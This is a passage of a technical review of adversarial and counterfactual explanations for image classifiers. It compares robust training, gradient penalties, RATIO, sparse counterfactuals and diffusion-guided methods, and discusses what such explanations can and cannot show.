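The ImageNet examples compare the network's top prediction with its second prediction or with the true class. For a truck that the network didn't label "trailer truck", the explanation added a gap between the cab and the trailer. Woods and colleagues conclude that the network needed a clear separation there to predict "trailer truck", and that it had learned to associate the lack of one with "tow truck". They attribute the network's failure to recognise a tabby cat to too little contrast in the stripes and whiskers. The network correctly labelled a vizsla, a reddish-brown hunting dog, but they think a more distinctive colour would have raised its confidence. For the network to label the dog a redbone, another reddish breed, the nose and eyes had to be darker.

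Their fourth example is a tightly cropped image of a Cairn terrier that the network classified as a lighter. They attribute the error to the pattern on the clothing behind the dog, and they read the "Cairn terrier" explanation as a sign that the texture needs to be more pronounced. Most of these readings involve texture, contrast or colour, which a Grad-CAM map can't show.

On CIFAR-10, a robust network labelled 68.4% of unaltered test images correctly. In one image it recognised a cat, and its Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "truck" were nearly the same, but the adversarial explanations for the two labels were very different. The "cat" explanation made the body blacker and almost removed the face. The "truck" explanation drew a truck over the middle of the picture and kept the corners, where a high-contrast area at the upper right resembled the edge of a trailer against the sky.

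Woods and colleagues take the dark body as evidence for "cat" and the face as evidence against it, perhaps because the face was too small for the network to recognise. They add that the cat was framed like many of the trucks in the training set. After changes of equal RMSE, the probability was only 0.31 for "cat" but 0.57 for "truck".

A gap between tractor and trailer appeared again in the CIFAR-10 examples. The probability of "truck" rose sharply when the search added the gap, and Woods and colleagues identify its absence as the main reason the network had missed the truck. The "car" explanation for the same image made the pillar beside the windscreen less steep and removed much of the colour around the wheel well.

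Two photographs of dogs were harder to interpret. The network called one a frog, and Woods and colleagues admit that the reasons were "hard to see at first". They settled on shading on the right side of the face that looked like frog skin, which the "frog" explanation exaggerated. The "dog" explanation made nearly the whole image redder and raised its contrast. In the other photograph, rounding off the upper half a little turned it into a bird's face. Its "dog" explanation extended a piece of white clothing further down to enclose a dark patch that served as a nose.

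### What supports the readings

Woods and colleagues present each altered image with the network's probabilities for it, so the user can see how the change affected the prediction as well as what changed in the image. For the dog that the network called a frog, no class had a probability above 0.27, even after large perturbations. The researchers conclude that the photograph was probably unlike anything in the training data, which a rescaled Grad-CAM map would not reveal.

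They also point out that the method doesn't require the result to look natural. Some other methods alter images using a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, and that network could add whiskers or wheels that the classifier ignores. Here every change comes from the classifier's own gradients, so if a recognisable wheel appears, the classifier must respond to some pattern of that kind.

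The gap in the truck appeared with two networks trained on different photographs, which gives it some further support. However, the same researchers interpreted both results, and they knew the target class each time.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether people can see the target class without being told what it is. They used robust networks to alter photographs towards one of nine animal categories, then showed each result for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose among the nine. When the changes were limited to an L2 norm of 30, people picked the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Perturbations from an ordinary network had no such effect. So viewers can often recognise the target class, but the experiment doesn't test claims about why the network didn't assign the original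 photograph to that class.

### Where the readings outrun the evidence

The network's probability applies to the whole altered image, but readers usually explain it by one part. The probability of "truck" rose after the search opened a gap, but the search also changed other pixels, which may account for some of the rise. One could check by keeping the perturbation around the gap and setting it to zero everywhere else. If the probability stays high, the gap was enough. Woods and colleagues also infer that the cat's face counted against "cat" because the search removed it. But the face may have weakly supported "cat", and the search may have replaced it with a solid dark shape because that had a stronger effect. Pasting the original face back into the altered image would show whether it raises or lowers the probability.

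An attack can change a pixel a lot even if that pixel contributed little to the original score. In a linear score $3a + b$ with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, the $b$ term supplies three quarters of the total. But the best L2 perturbation is proportional to the slopes, 3 and 1, so it changes $a$ three times as much as $b$. This perturbation would be the same for any other values of $a$ and $b$. Where the score is linear, a perturbation therefore shows what would raise the score, but not what each pixel contributed to it.

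This makes the unaltered parts of the picture hard to interpret. Woods and colleagues count the preserved corners of the cat photograph as support for "truck", but a search also leaves pixels unchanged when the network hardly responds to them. They also count the cat's body as support, although the search changed it heavily, because the search kept its general structure and raised its contrast. Since they count both changed and unchanged regions as support, depending on the picture, another reader could interpret the same image differently. Greying out the corners and measuring the "truck" score, as masking methods do, would show whether the corners support "truck" or hardly affect the score.

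The final probabilities, 0.31 for "cat" and 0.57 for "truck", show how far the search could raise each class within the same budget. Both are lower bounds, because a better search might have reached a higher probability for "cat", for example. Woods and colleagues treat them as distances, and conclude that the photograph is much closer to the region of trucks than to that of cats. But the network had labelled the photograph a cat, so it was already inside the cat region.

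The low value may have more to do with cats in general than with this one. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 32.8% of unaltered cat images, against an average of 15.5% for all classes. Under attack, the error rose to 82.4% for cats and 56.4% on average. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) still lists cats and deer as the most vulnerable classes.

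*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the network does badly on cats because they share many features with dogs. If so, a darker, furrier body would raise both the cat and dog logits, and softmax would divide the probability between the two classes. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because "truck" also has a similar class, "automobile".

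One could find out by pushing many photographs towards each class at the same $\rho$. We would learn something about this photograph from its final probability of 0.31 if most others reached 0.6 for "cat", but very little if most also stopped near 0.3. The code that Woods and colleagues released can already do most of this. According to Ecosyste.ms' *adversarial-explanations-cifar*, an online copy of its documentation, it makes an explanation for each of the ten classes for every image, at a size that the user sets.

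### Choosing the size

If $\rho$ is large enough, an adversarial explanation could show what the class looks like in general and very little about the decision being explained. The CIFAR-10 network used for the readings above does no better than guessing against attacks with an RMSE of about 0.07, and the example in the released code uses 0.1. At that size, the original photograph does little to limit which label the search can reach.

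To explain a particular mistake, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis limit the change to the image to an L2 size of 12 (an RMSE of 0.03), so that the original features remain. In one example, a robust network mistook a sidewinder for a horned viper, another snake. Raising the "horned viper" score made the spikes above the eyes more pronounced, and raising the "sidewinder" score strengthened the blotches on the skin. To see what the network has learned about a class, they raise the limit to 35 (an RMSE of 0.09) and start from random noise. The 0.075 that Woods and colleagues used for the sandwich is much closer to this second setting.

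Recognisable objects appear even when the search starts from noise instead of a photograph. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) uses the same kind of search to generate pictures of a chosen class from random starting points. People chose the target category 70% of the time when Gaziv and colleagues started from noise, compared with 60% when they started from photographs. Their budget of 30 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.077 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is about the size of the changes in the sandwich explanations. Changes of that size, made by following a robust network's gradients, can therefore produce a recognisable object without relying on anything in the starting image.

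General pictures of this kind can still reveal what a network has learned. For "great white shark", Woods and colleagues found that their ImageNet explanations added water more than anything else, which they attributed to the amount of water in the training photographs. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used another network, started from noise, and got what looked like the bars of a diving cage. When they confined the change to fewer pixels, a fin and a black-and-white body appeared instead. These are plausible clues to the training data, but they don't explain why a network misclassified a particular photograph of a shark.

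To find which features of an explanation depend on the photograph, a user could make a second explanation from noise, with the same class and size $\rho$, and compare the two. The wrinkle that became a donut's hole would appear only in the explanation made from the photograph, while a generic pair of horse's legs might appear in both. Trying several sizes also helps, because features that appear at a small $\rho$ needed less change to the original. In one series for "dog", Woods and colleagues found that the explanation from a network with adversarial training alone built on a small dog-like patch around the nostrils. Explanations from two networks trained with their own method were based more on the shading of the face and reshaped its left side into a larger dog.

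A smaller perturbation budget keeps the explanation closer to the original photograph but makes the changes harder to see. Even on a robust network, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis had to magnify their perturbations fivefold to make them visible.

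## Why does the method need a robust network?

The horse's legs and the gap in the truck both appeared in searches on robust networks. On an ordinary network, the same kind of search produces something close to static, even when larger changes are allowed. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein give an example in which an ordinary network assigned a photograph probabilities of 0.63 for "car" and 0.36 for "ship". They searched for the highest score for each label within L2 limits from 0.5 to 3 (RMSEs of 0.009 to 0.054 for a CIFAR-10 image). The smallest limit was enough to bring either label to a probability of 1.00, and the larger limits only added more high-frequency noise.

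### Why ordinary perturbations look like noise

On the ordinary 18-layer network that Woods and colleagues measured, changes of less than one grey level per value shifted the true and false logits by a combined average of 26.1. The search therefore does not need to build a wheel or an ear, because it can shift the logits further by changing many values slightly, each in the direction of its slope. Ordinary training does not make neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, and where the slopes jump from one pixel to the next, the perturbation jumps too. Woods and colleagues found that the slopes varied widely. The largest in an image averaged 3.9, about 76 times the overall average.

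Learning such slopes can make a network more accurate. Suppose that photographs of one class are brighter by 0.003 at 5,000 scattered pixel values and darker by 0.003 at another 5,000, that a second class has the reverse pattern, and that each value varies independently between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could see the pattern. But a network that added the first 5,000 values, subtracted the other 5,000 and divided by 10,000 would get an average of 0.003 for one class and −0.003 for the other, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. It would classify about 99.9% of photographs correctly. Changing each value by 0.006, or 1.5 grey levels, would turn one class's pattern into the other's, and the change would look like static.

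Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real photographs contain many patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

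It is a robust feature if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst perturbation from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor ears over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

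To test this, they added a small perturbation to each training photograph so that an ordinary network would give it a different label, then recorded that label as correct. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave all photographs of the same class the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

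| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed substitute class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network was never trained on a dog image that a person would consider correctly labelled, so it must have learned about dogs mostly from the perturbations. With random relabelling, it could also learn a little from visible features, because a perturbation may add a trace of them. Giving each class a fixed substitute label largely prevents this, since relying on visible features would then lead the network to wrong answers.

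If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the static is a faithful explanation that nobody can read. It shows patterns that help the network label new photographs, so a method that cleaned up the picture would hide some of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on these patterns. Getting an explanation that is both requires training the network differently.

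Some noisy perturbations may not reflect real evidence. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both exist, citing perturbations built so that no network could learn anything useful from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard, under which a network should be able to learn good representations from non-robust features alone if they are as useful as natural ones. A noisy perturbation of an ordinary network may therefore mix real evidence with accidents of training, and a viewer cannot tell which is which by looking at it.

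### Slopes that say nothing about the classifier

The slopes of an ordinary network can also contain structure that has no effect on its answers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit of a network:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

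Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. If $g$ were a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that formed a picture of a teapot, large enough weights would make the teapot appear in the gradient map of every class without changing the classifier's accuracy.

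This is a problem for saliency maps that use logits, including Grad-CAM and the maps of Simonyan and colleagues. The search that Woods and colleagues use avoids this problem because it follows the gradient of a probability. A probability depends only on the differences between the logits, so adding $\nabla g$ to every logit's gradient leaves the probability's gradient unchanged.

A second trick, however, does affect gradients taken after softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but its slope with respect to each input value can change by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a slope can change by up to 10. The ripple could send an adversarial search in useless directions. But it couldn't fake the result, because the difference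 in loss between the original and altered images would still be correct to within $2\epsilon$. A gradient map has no such check because it shows only the slope.

Given this freedom, it is odd that the gradients of ordinary networks show any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier also contains a rough model of what each class looks like. If we treat the logit of a class as the log-probability of an image given that class, up to a constant, then the gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class under this model. How recognisable the gradient looks would depend on how well the model fits real photographs.

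They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks to fit the photographs better or worse in this sense. They then altered random inputs to raise the logit of a class, and used an independent classifier to label the results. It recognised 59.5% of the images from an ordinary network, 72.8% from the network with the better fit, and 16.4% from the one with the worse fit. The highest figure, 80.1%, came from a network trained simply to have small gradients. None of the images looked realistic, but those from the small-gradient and better-fitting networks were smoother and less noisy.

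This helps explain why the search can draw a horse over a sandwich. It also supports the earlier worry that a large perturbation may show what the network treats as a typical horse, which may not be what the network used to tell horses from sandwiches.

### What robust training changes

Tsipras and colleagues found that large adversarial perturbations of images, computed using robust networks, produce features people recognise. Researchers now call the underlying property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the gradients with respect to the pixels form patterns that look relevant to a person. Adversarial training only penalises a network for changing its answer under small perturbations, and doesn't directly optimise for this property.

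Ilyas and colleagues explain the connection with a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier has a gradient in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the variance, so directions in which the points vary little get a large weight, even if the two classes hardly differ there.

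Take two directions, with $\mu = (1,\, 0.1)$ and variances of 1 and 0.01. The classes differ ten times as much in the first direction, but the ordinary gradient is $(1,\, 10)$, so an attack almost entirely follows the second. Robust training replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the size of the attacks and $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\lambda = 1$ for illustration gives variances of about 2.6 and 1.1, and a gradient of about $(0.38,\, 0.09)$. Now the attack mainly follows the first direction, along which the typical members of the two classes really differ. The price is that the classifier makes less use of the second direction, which was a reliable clue.

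*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) gives a geometric version of the same account. Realistic images make up a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and researchers call this part the image manifold. An ordinary network's decision boundary can tilt so that the shortest path from an image across the boundary leaves the manifold, and the altered image then looks like a photograph with noise on it. Kim and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes the tilt, so that the shortest path leads towards realistic images of the other class.

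To measure how realistic adversarial examples were, researchers trained a generative model on each of three image sets and used it to find a realistic counterpart for every adversarial example. Adversarial examples from robust networks lay closer to their counterparts than those from ordinary networks, and the distance shrank further when the training attacks were stronger. However, a model trained only on real images can't easily reproduce static, so the larger distances for ordinary networks may partly reflect how noisy their perturbations look. A small experiment with two-dimensional points avoids this problem because the researchers could see the decision boundary directly. The boundary tilted under ordinary training and straightened as they strengthened the attacks.

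Kim and colleagues also tested whether the robust gradients were more faithful or only looked better. They blanked out the pixels that a gradient map ranked highest in every CIFAR-10 image, trained new networks on what was left, and measured how far accuracy fell. If the map is good, blanking out those pixels should remove the useful ones and cause a large fall. They also ran the reverse test, blanking out the lowest-ranked pixels. Maps from networks trained against stronger attacks did better in all but one of the combinations of training and map they tried. This is evidence that robust gradients are more faithful about where the useful pixels are, but the tests don't show what the pattern in those pixels means.

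Perceptual alignment depends more on the gradient's direction than on its length. A gradient has a part that leads to other realistic images and a part that leads away from them. Halving both parts would make the network more robust, but a perturbation of a fixed size would look exactly the same. The perturbation becomes readable only if the second part shrinks more than the first. This happens when training penalises all slopes and the network needs only some of them to classify photographs correctly.

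### A penalty on the slopes

Woods and colleagues apply that pressure directly. During training, they add a term to the loss that grows with the slopes of the logits at the pixels:

$$\text{penalty} = \psi \cdot \frac{|d_1|^z + |d_2|^z + \dots + |d_N|^z}{N}$$

Here $d_j$ is the slope of one class's logit at input value $j$, $N$ is the number of input values, and $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual exponent, $z = 2$, penalises large slopes much more than small ones. Each training step draws one class at random, which needs only one extra backward pass per image, whereas penalising all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 1,000. On CIFAR-10, using up to eight classes per step made almost no difference. The penalty would also discourage a shared function like the teapot, which would add slopes to every logit without improving any answer.

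At moderate strengths, the penalty has little effect on accuracy. Woods and colleagues use the robustness area, explained below, to summarise how well a network withstands attacks. With $\psi = 4$, a CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary network, and its robustness area tripled from 0.0013 to 0.0039. But readable pictures required a much stronger penalty. At $\psi = 220$, accuracy was down to 84.5% and many perturbations still looked like random noise. At $\psi = 12{,}000$, they looked like deliberate changes to the object, but accuracy had dropped to 56.5%.

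Two changes recovered much of that loss. A ReLU has a sharp corner where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, which makes slopes hard to control by gradual training. Replacing the corner with a short curve raised accuracy from 56.5% to 78.0% at the same $\psi$. Adjusting $\psi$ automatically during training, so that the penalty grew only as the network learned, raised accuracy to 81.0%.

The penalty applies only at the training images, and a slope of zero there doesn't rule out a steep change a short distance away. Adversarial training searches for such changes, so Woods and colleagues combined the penalty with a version of it in which half of each batch consists of unaltered photographs.

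### Four networks compared

To compare networks, Woods and colleagues plot accuracy against the largest perturbation that an attacker may use. The robustness area is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If accuracy falls in a roughly straight line, the area is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,S\,(A - N)$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on unaltered images, $N$ is here the naive accuracy, and $S$ is the RMSE at which the network does no better than the naive classifier. For a network with $A = 0.684$ and $S = 0.07$, this gives 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0197. A second version of the area counts an attack as successful only when the correct class falls below the probability of a random guess.

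The table compares four CIFAR-10 networks with the same 44-layer design. The last column describes their adversarial explanations at an RMSE of 0.15, or 38 grey levels.

| Training | Accuracy | Robustness area | Area to random guess | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | Static |
| Adversarial training only | 87.4% | 0.0107 | 0.0153 | Some features, but "car" and "cat" look much alike |
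| Gradient penalty, no adversarial training | 68.7% | 0.0151 | 0.0423 | Clear features |
| Both | 68.4% | 0.0197 | 0.0450 | Clear features |

The explanations improve in the same order as the second area does. For one photograph, Woods and colleagues judged which network gave the most compelling explanation for each of the ten classes. They chose the network with both kinds of training seven times, the one with the penalty alone twice, and the one with adversarial training alone once. These are the researchers' own judgements of a single image, so a proper study with human users is needed.

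The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient penalty, because the two networks with clear explanations lost about 19 more percentage points of accuracy than the one with adversarial training alone. That network was also trained against attacks with a limit of 0.01, one-fifteenth the size of the explanations. Woods and colleagues found that, among networks of similar accuracy, the best adversarial training matched their penalty on the first area but not the second.

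On ImageNet, the best combination reached a robustness area of 0.0053, 2.4 times the previous record. Accuracy on unaltered test photographs fell from 65.6% to 42.2%, so the network used for the ImageNet explanations got more than half of them wrong.

### RATIO and high scores without features

Later results suggest that readable explanations don't require losing this much accuracy. Augustin and colleagues trained larger CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5 (an RMSE of 0.009). With adversarial training alone, their network had an accuracy of 90.8%, and its counterfactual images showed pointed ears on cats, wheels on cars and antlers on deer, so the gradient penalty isn't needed for recognisable features. These features often appeared when the change to the image had an L2 size of 1 (an RMSE of 0.018), and the researchers question whether it makes sense to demand robustness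 to larger changes.

They did find another fault in adversarial training that affects how one reads the probabilities. Networks trained this way can be very confident about images unlike any in their training data. A search may then reach a high probability before any feature of the class is visible, and the number beside the picture tells the user little. Their method, RATIO, adds a second set of photographs that belong to none of the classes:

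$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_i} L(e_y, \hat p_f(z))\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_o} L(\mathbf{1}/K, \hat p_f(z))\Big]$$

The first part is ordinary adversarial training, where $e_y$ is full confidence in the correct label and $\hat p_f$ is the network's probabilities. The second part takes an unrelated photograph, finds the nearby version $z$ on which the network is most confident, and trains the network to give all $K$ classes the same probability on $z$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts.

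One example is a photograph of the digit 5 that two networks misread as a 6. With changes to the image limited to an L2 distance of 0.5, the adversarially trained network gave "5" a probability of 0.94. The RATIO network gave it 0.19, and reached 0.89 only at a limit of 1. Augustin and colleagues report that a RATIO network's confidence in a class tends to become high only after features of that class have appeared. For CIFAR-10 photographs, however, RATIO and adversarial training produced counterfactual images that looked very similar.

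The version of RATIO that they recommend for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 96.2% for their ordinary network. Under attack at an RMSE of 0.009, it still classified 70.5% of images correctly, while the ordinary network classified none correctly. That is higher than the 68.4% that the most robust network of Woods and colleagues reached on unattacked photographs. The 2019 accuracies are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a network must lose to become robust. The loss does depend on the task. RATIO lost only 1.1 points on Restricted ImageNet, which uses part of ImageNet's classes, but 7.1 points on CIFAR-100.

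### Is it an explanation of the right network?

People usually want to understand the network they have, which in most cases is an ordinary one. If they train a robust network and explain that instead, they are explaining a different network, which may behave quite differently. In the four-network comparison, the ordinary network misclassifies about 780 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the most robust one misclassifies about 3,160. So at least three quarters of the robust network's mistakes are on images that the ordinary network classifies correctly, and explaining those mistakes doesn't show where the ordinary network goes wrong.

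A robust network differs from an ordinary one in more than accuracy. According to Ilyas and colleagues, robust training makes explanations readable by removing the features that people can't read. The ordinary network relies on these features, so explaining a robust network in its place leaves out part of what the user wanted to know. Robust training may also change how much a network depends on shape and texture, which would make the explanation misleading about the features that remain.

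One reply is to use the robust network for the actual task, so that the same network makes the decision and provides the explanation. This may be reasonable where people need to check decisions and accuracy falls by one to three points, as it did for RATIO on two of its image sets, but it is harder to defend at a loss of 20 points. Kim and colleagues found that the trade-off within adversarial training was almost continuous, with each gain in the quality of gradient maps reducing accuracy somewhat, so a user has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more readable maps.

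Srinivas and Fleuret offer evidence that a robust network can help explain an ordinary one. They took gradient maps from several networks, replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important with the image's average value, and tested the same ordinary network on the resulting images. Its accuracy fell less with maps from a network trained to have small gradients than with maps from its own gradients. The two networks had similar accuracy on CIFAR-100, 76.6% for the small-gradient network and 78.0% for the ordinary one.

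This experiment supports using one network's map of where the evidence is to explain another network. It gives much less support to doing the same with an adversarial explanation, which is supposed to show what the evidence looks like. Two networks could both ignore the sky behind a bird, and so agree on the least important pixels, even if one recognised the bird by its beak and the other by a pattern in its feathers that people can't see.

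The two kinds of evidence may be less separate than this suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with robust, recognisable patterns. An ordinary network that responds to faint detail in a feather might then also respond to feathers. But the paper also describes non-robust features that are independent artefacts of the dataset, and a robust network's explanation would not show these.

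A user can check whether a robust network's explanation of a particular picture applies to the ordinary network by giving the ordinary network the same altered image. Suppose the explanation adds a trailer gap and raises the robust network's score for "truck". If the ordinary network's score for "truck" also rises, that network responds to the change as a whole, though possibly because of a different part of it. If the score doesn't change, the explanation doesn't apply to the ordinary network, even if it looks convincing.

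## Can an ordinary network be explained in the same way?

An unrestricted search on an ordinary network produces a change that looks like static. Restricting what the search may change can give a readable picture without retraining the network. Researchers have tried concentrating the change on fewer pixels, using an image generator to rule out unrealistic results, and measuring distance with a separate robust network. Elliott and colleagues use a perceptual loss for the same purpose, but their method's final output is a heat map.

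### Changing fewer pixels

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, keep the search for the highest class probability within a budget, but measure the budget differently. On ImageNet photographs, an L2 budget let the search change the background as well as the object. They replaced it with the size

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

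with $p = 1.5$. Where the score is linear with slopes $w_i$, and no pixel reaches black or white, the best change of a given size satisfies

$$|\delta_i| \propto |w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$$

With $p = 2$, a pixel value with ten times the slope of another changes ten times as much. With $p = 1.5$, it changes a hundred times as much, so the change is concentrated in far fewer pixels. With $p = 1$, the changes were so sparse that single pixels took on unnatural colours. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged the results for $p = 1.5$ more realistic and subtle than those for $p = 2$, but no more meaningful.

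Making the changes sparse was not enough to explain an ordinary network. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the search reached high confidence in the target class without adding any recognisable feature of it. This is unsurprising, because the formula only concentrates the change where the slope is steepest. Boreiko and colleagues therefore used a robust network for their other examples, although its ImageNet accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

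The researchers did find a way to apply a discovery from the robust network to ordinary ones. When they altered photographs to make the robust network more likely to label them "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, shapes like text kept appearing. Almost none of the 1,300 training photographs of these apples contained text apart from watermarks, but 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those had the same one, from the agency iStockphoto. The researchers then added that watermark to the test photographs and measured precision, the share of images labelled "Granny Smith" that really showed one. Precision fell from 90.3% to 53.2% on the ordinary ResNet-50, and from 90.3% to 68.3% on a much more accurate ordinary network.

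The altered images suggested testing the watermark, and adding it showed that ordinary networks responded to it too. The same search turned a coral reef into a tiger shark for one label, but for "white shark" it produced only a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of diving cages, and Roberts and Tsiligkaridis had also seen these in their images. This approach can't find a shortcut that only the ordinary network uses, because the shortcut would not appear in the robust network's images.

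### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn a noisy picture into a realistic image by removing a little noise at a time. To make a counterfactual image, one adds noise to the original photograph, then uses the classifier's gradient to push the picture towards the target class while the model removes the noise. The model should also remove any static that the gradient adds.

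The classifier learned from clean photographs, so it needs a clean image to give a useful gradient. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ways of getting a clean image. DiME runs the denoising to the end at every step, which is slow. FastDiME estimates it in one step, which is faster but less accurate.

An ordinary network's gradient is noisy even on a clean image, so *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses a robust network's gradient to filter the noise from the gradient that guides the image changes. The method can therefore explain an ordinary network, but the robust network influences which features appear in the picture.

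ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2023, filters an attack through the diffusion model instead. Let $D(x)$ be the image after the model has added noise to $x$ and removed it again. The attack then follows

$$\nabla_x f(D(x)) = J_D(x)^\top\, \nabla f(D(x))$$

where the matrix $J_D$ records how each output pixel depends on each input pixel. If the model wipes out a faint checkerboard, adding one to $x$ leaves $D(x)$ unchanged, so the filtered gradient has no component in that direction. ACE also penalises large changes and, at the end, restores the original pixels in parts of the image, according to Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*.

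FiRe, the method of Zeng and colleagues, mixes the photograph with noise once, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and keeps to that noise level instead of following the denoising process from start to finish. A second network turns the mixture into a clean image in a single step. FiRe then computes the classifier's gradient at the clean image, carries it back through the second network, and uses the result to change the mixture. It repeats this cycle up to 15 times, stopping once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. FiRe made 1,000 counterfactual images in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest recent method in the comparison.

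FiRe also uses a saliency map to decide where changes may appear. It takes the gradient of the target logit with respect to the pixels and selects the few per cent of pixels where the gradient is strongest (5% for smiles in one set of faces). It then keeps only the largest connected patch of these pixels and enlarges it slightly. Pixels outside the patch stay unchanged.

This makes the edits tidy, but Srinivas and Fleuret showed that the gradient of a logit can change while the network's answers stay the same. Keeping only the largest patch could also hide a shortcut. If a smile classifier relied partly on a small tag in the corner of the photograph, and the mouth formed the larger patch, FiRe would edit only the mouth.

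### A robust network's sense of distance

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) explains ordinary classifiers and uses a robust network only to measure how far apart two images are. The images come from StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image.

To turn a cat into a dog, the method finds one code for the cat photograph and another for a real photograph of a dog, and places a row of codes between them. It then adjusts the codes in the middle to minimise

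$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2$$

Here $g(z_i)$ is the picture from the $i$-th code, and $h_k$ gives that picture's activations at layer $k$ of a robust ResNet-50. The weights $w_k$ stop large layers from dominating, and $\delta t$ is the spacing between codes. $E$ is small when each picture differs little from the next in the robust network's features. The resulting path approximates a geodesic, the shortest route under this measure of distance.

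The method then lets the dog end of the path move and adds a loss for the classifier's answer. Every 50 steps, it gives that loss more weight and moves the end of the path to the point that is closest to the cat but that the classifier already labels "dog". The path shortens until it ends at a dog that resembles the original cat in pose and background. The starting dog photograph has little effect on the result. With 15 different starting dogs, the final images differed from one another about a fifth as much as random pairs of dogs do.

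On photographs of animal faces, 95% of the geodesic method's final images got the target label. REVISE, an older method that measures distance in pixels, reached 98%, but its images still resembled the original class. Zaher and colleagues measured this with a semantic margin, which is an image's average distance to the 16 nearest training images of other classes, minus its average distance to the 16 nearest of the target class. They measured these distances in the features of another robust network. REVISE scored −0.48, the best earlier method 0.05, and the geodesic method 0.74. The geodesic method scored 0.42 in another of their comparisons, which seems to use the same set-up.

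They attribute this result to the distance measure, which they say heavily penalizes adversarial changes. But the formula for $E$ penalizes a change only as much as it alters the robust network's features, so static that the robust network ignores receives almost no penalty. Starting from a real dog may do as much as the distance measure to keep the search away from static, since the earlier methods in the comparison all start from the cat. Running the whole method with an ordinary network's distances would help separate the two effects.

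### What a realistic picture can get wrong

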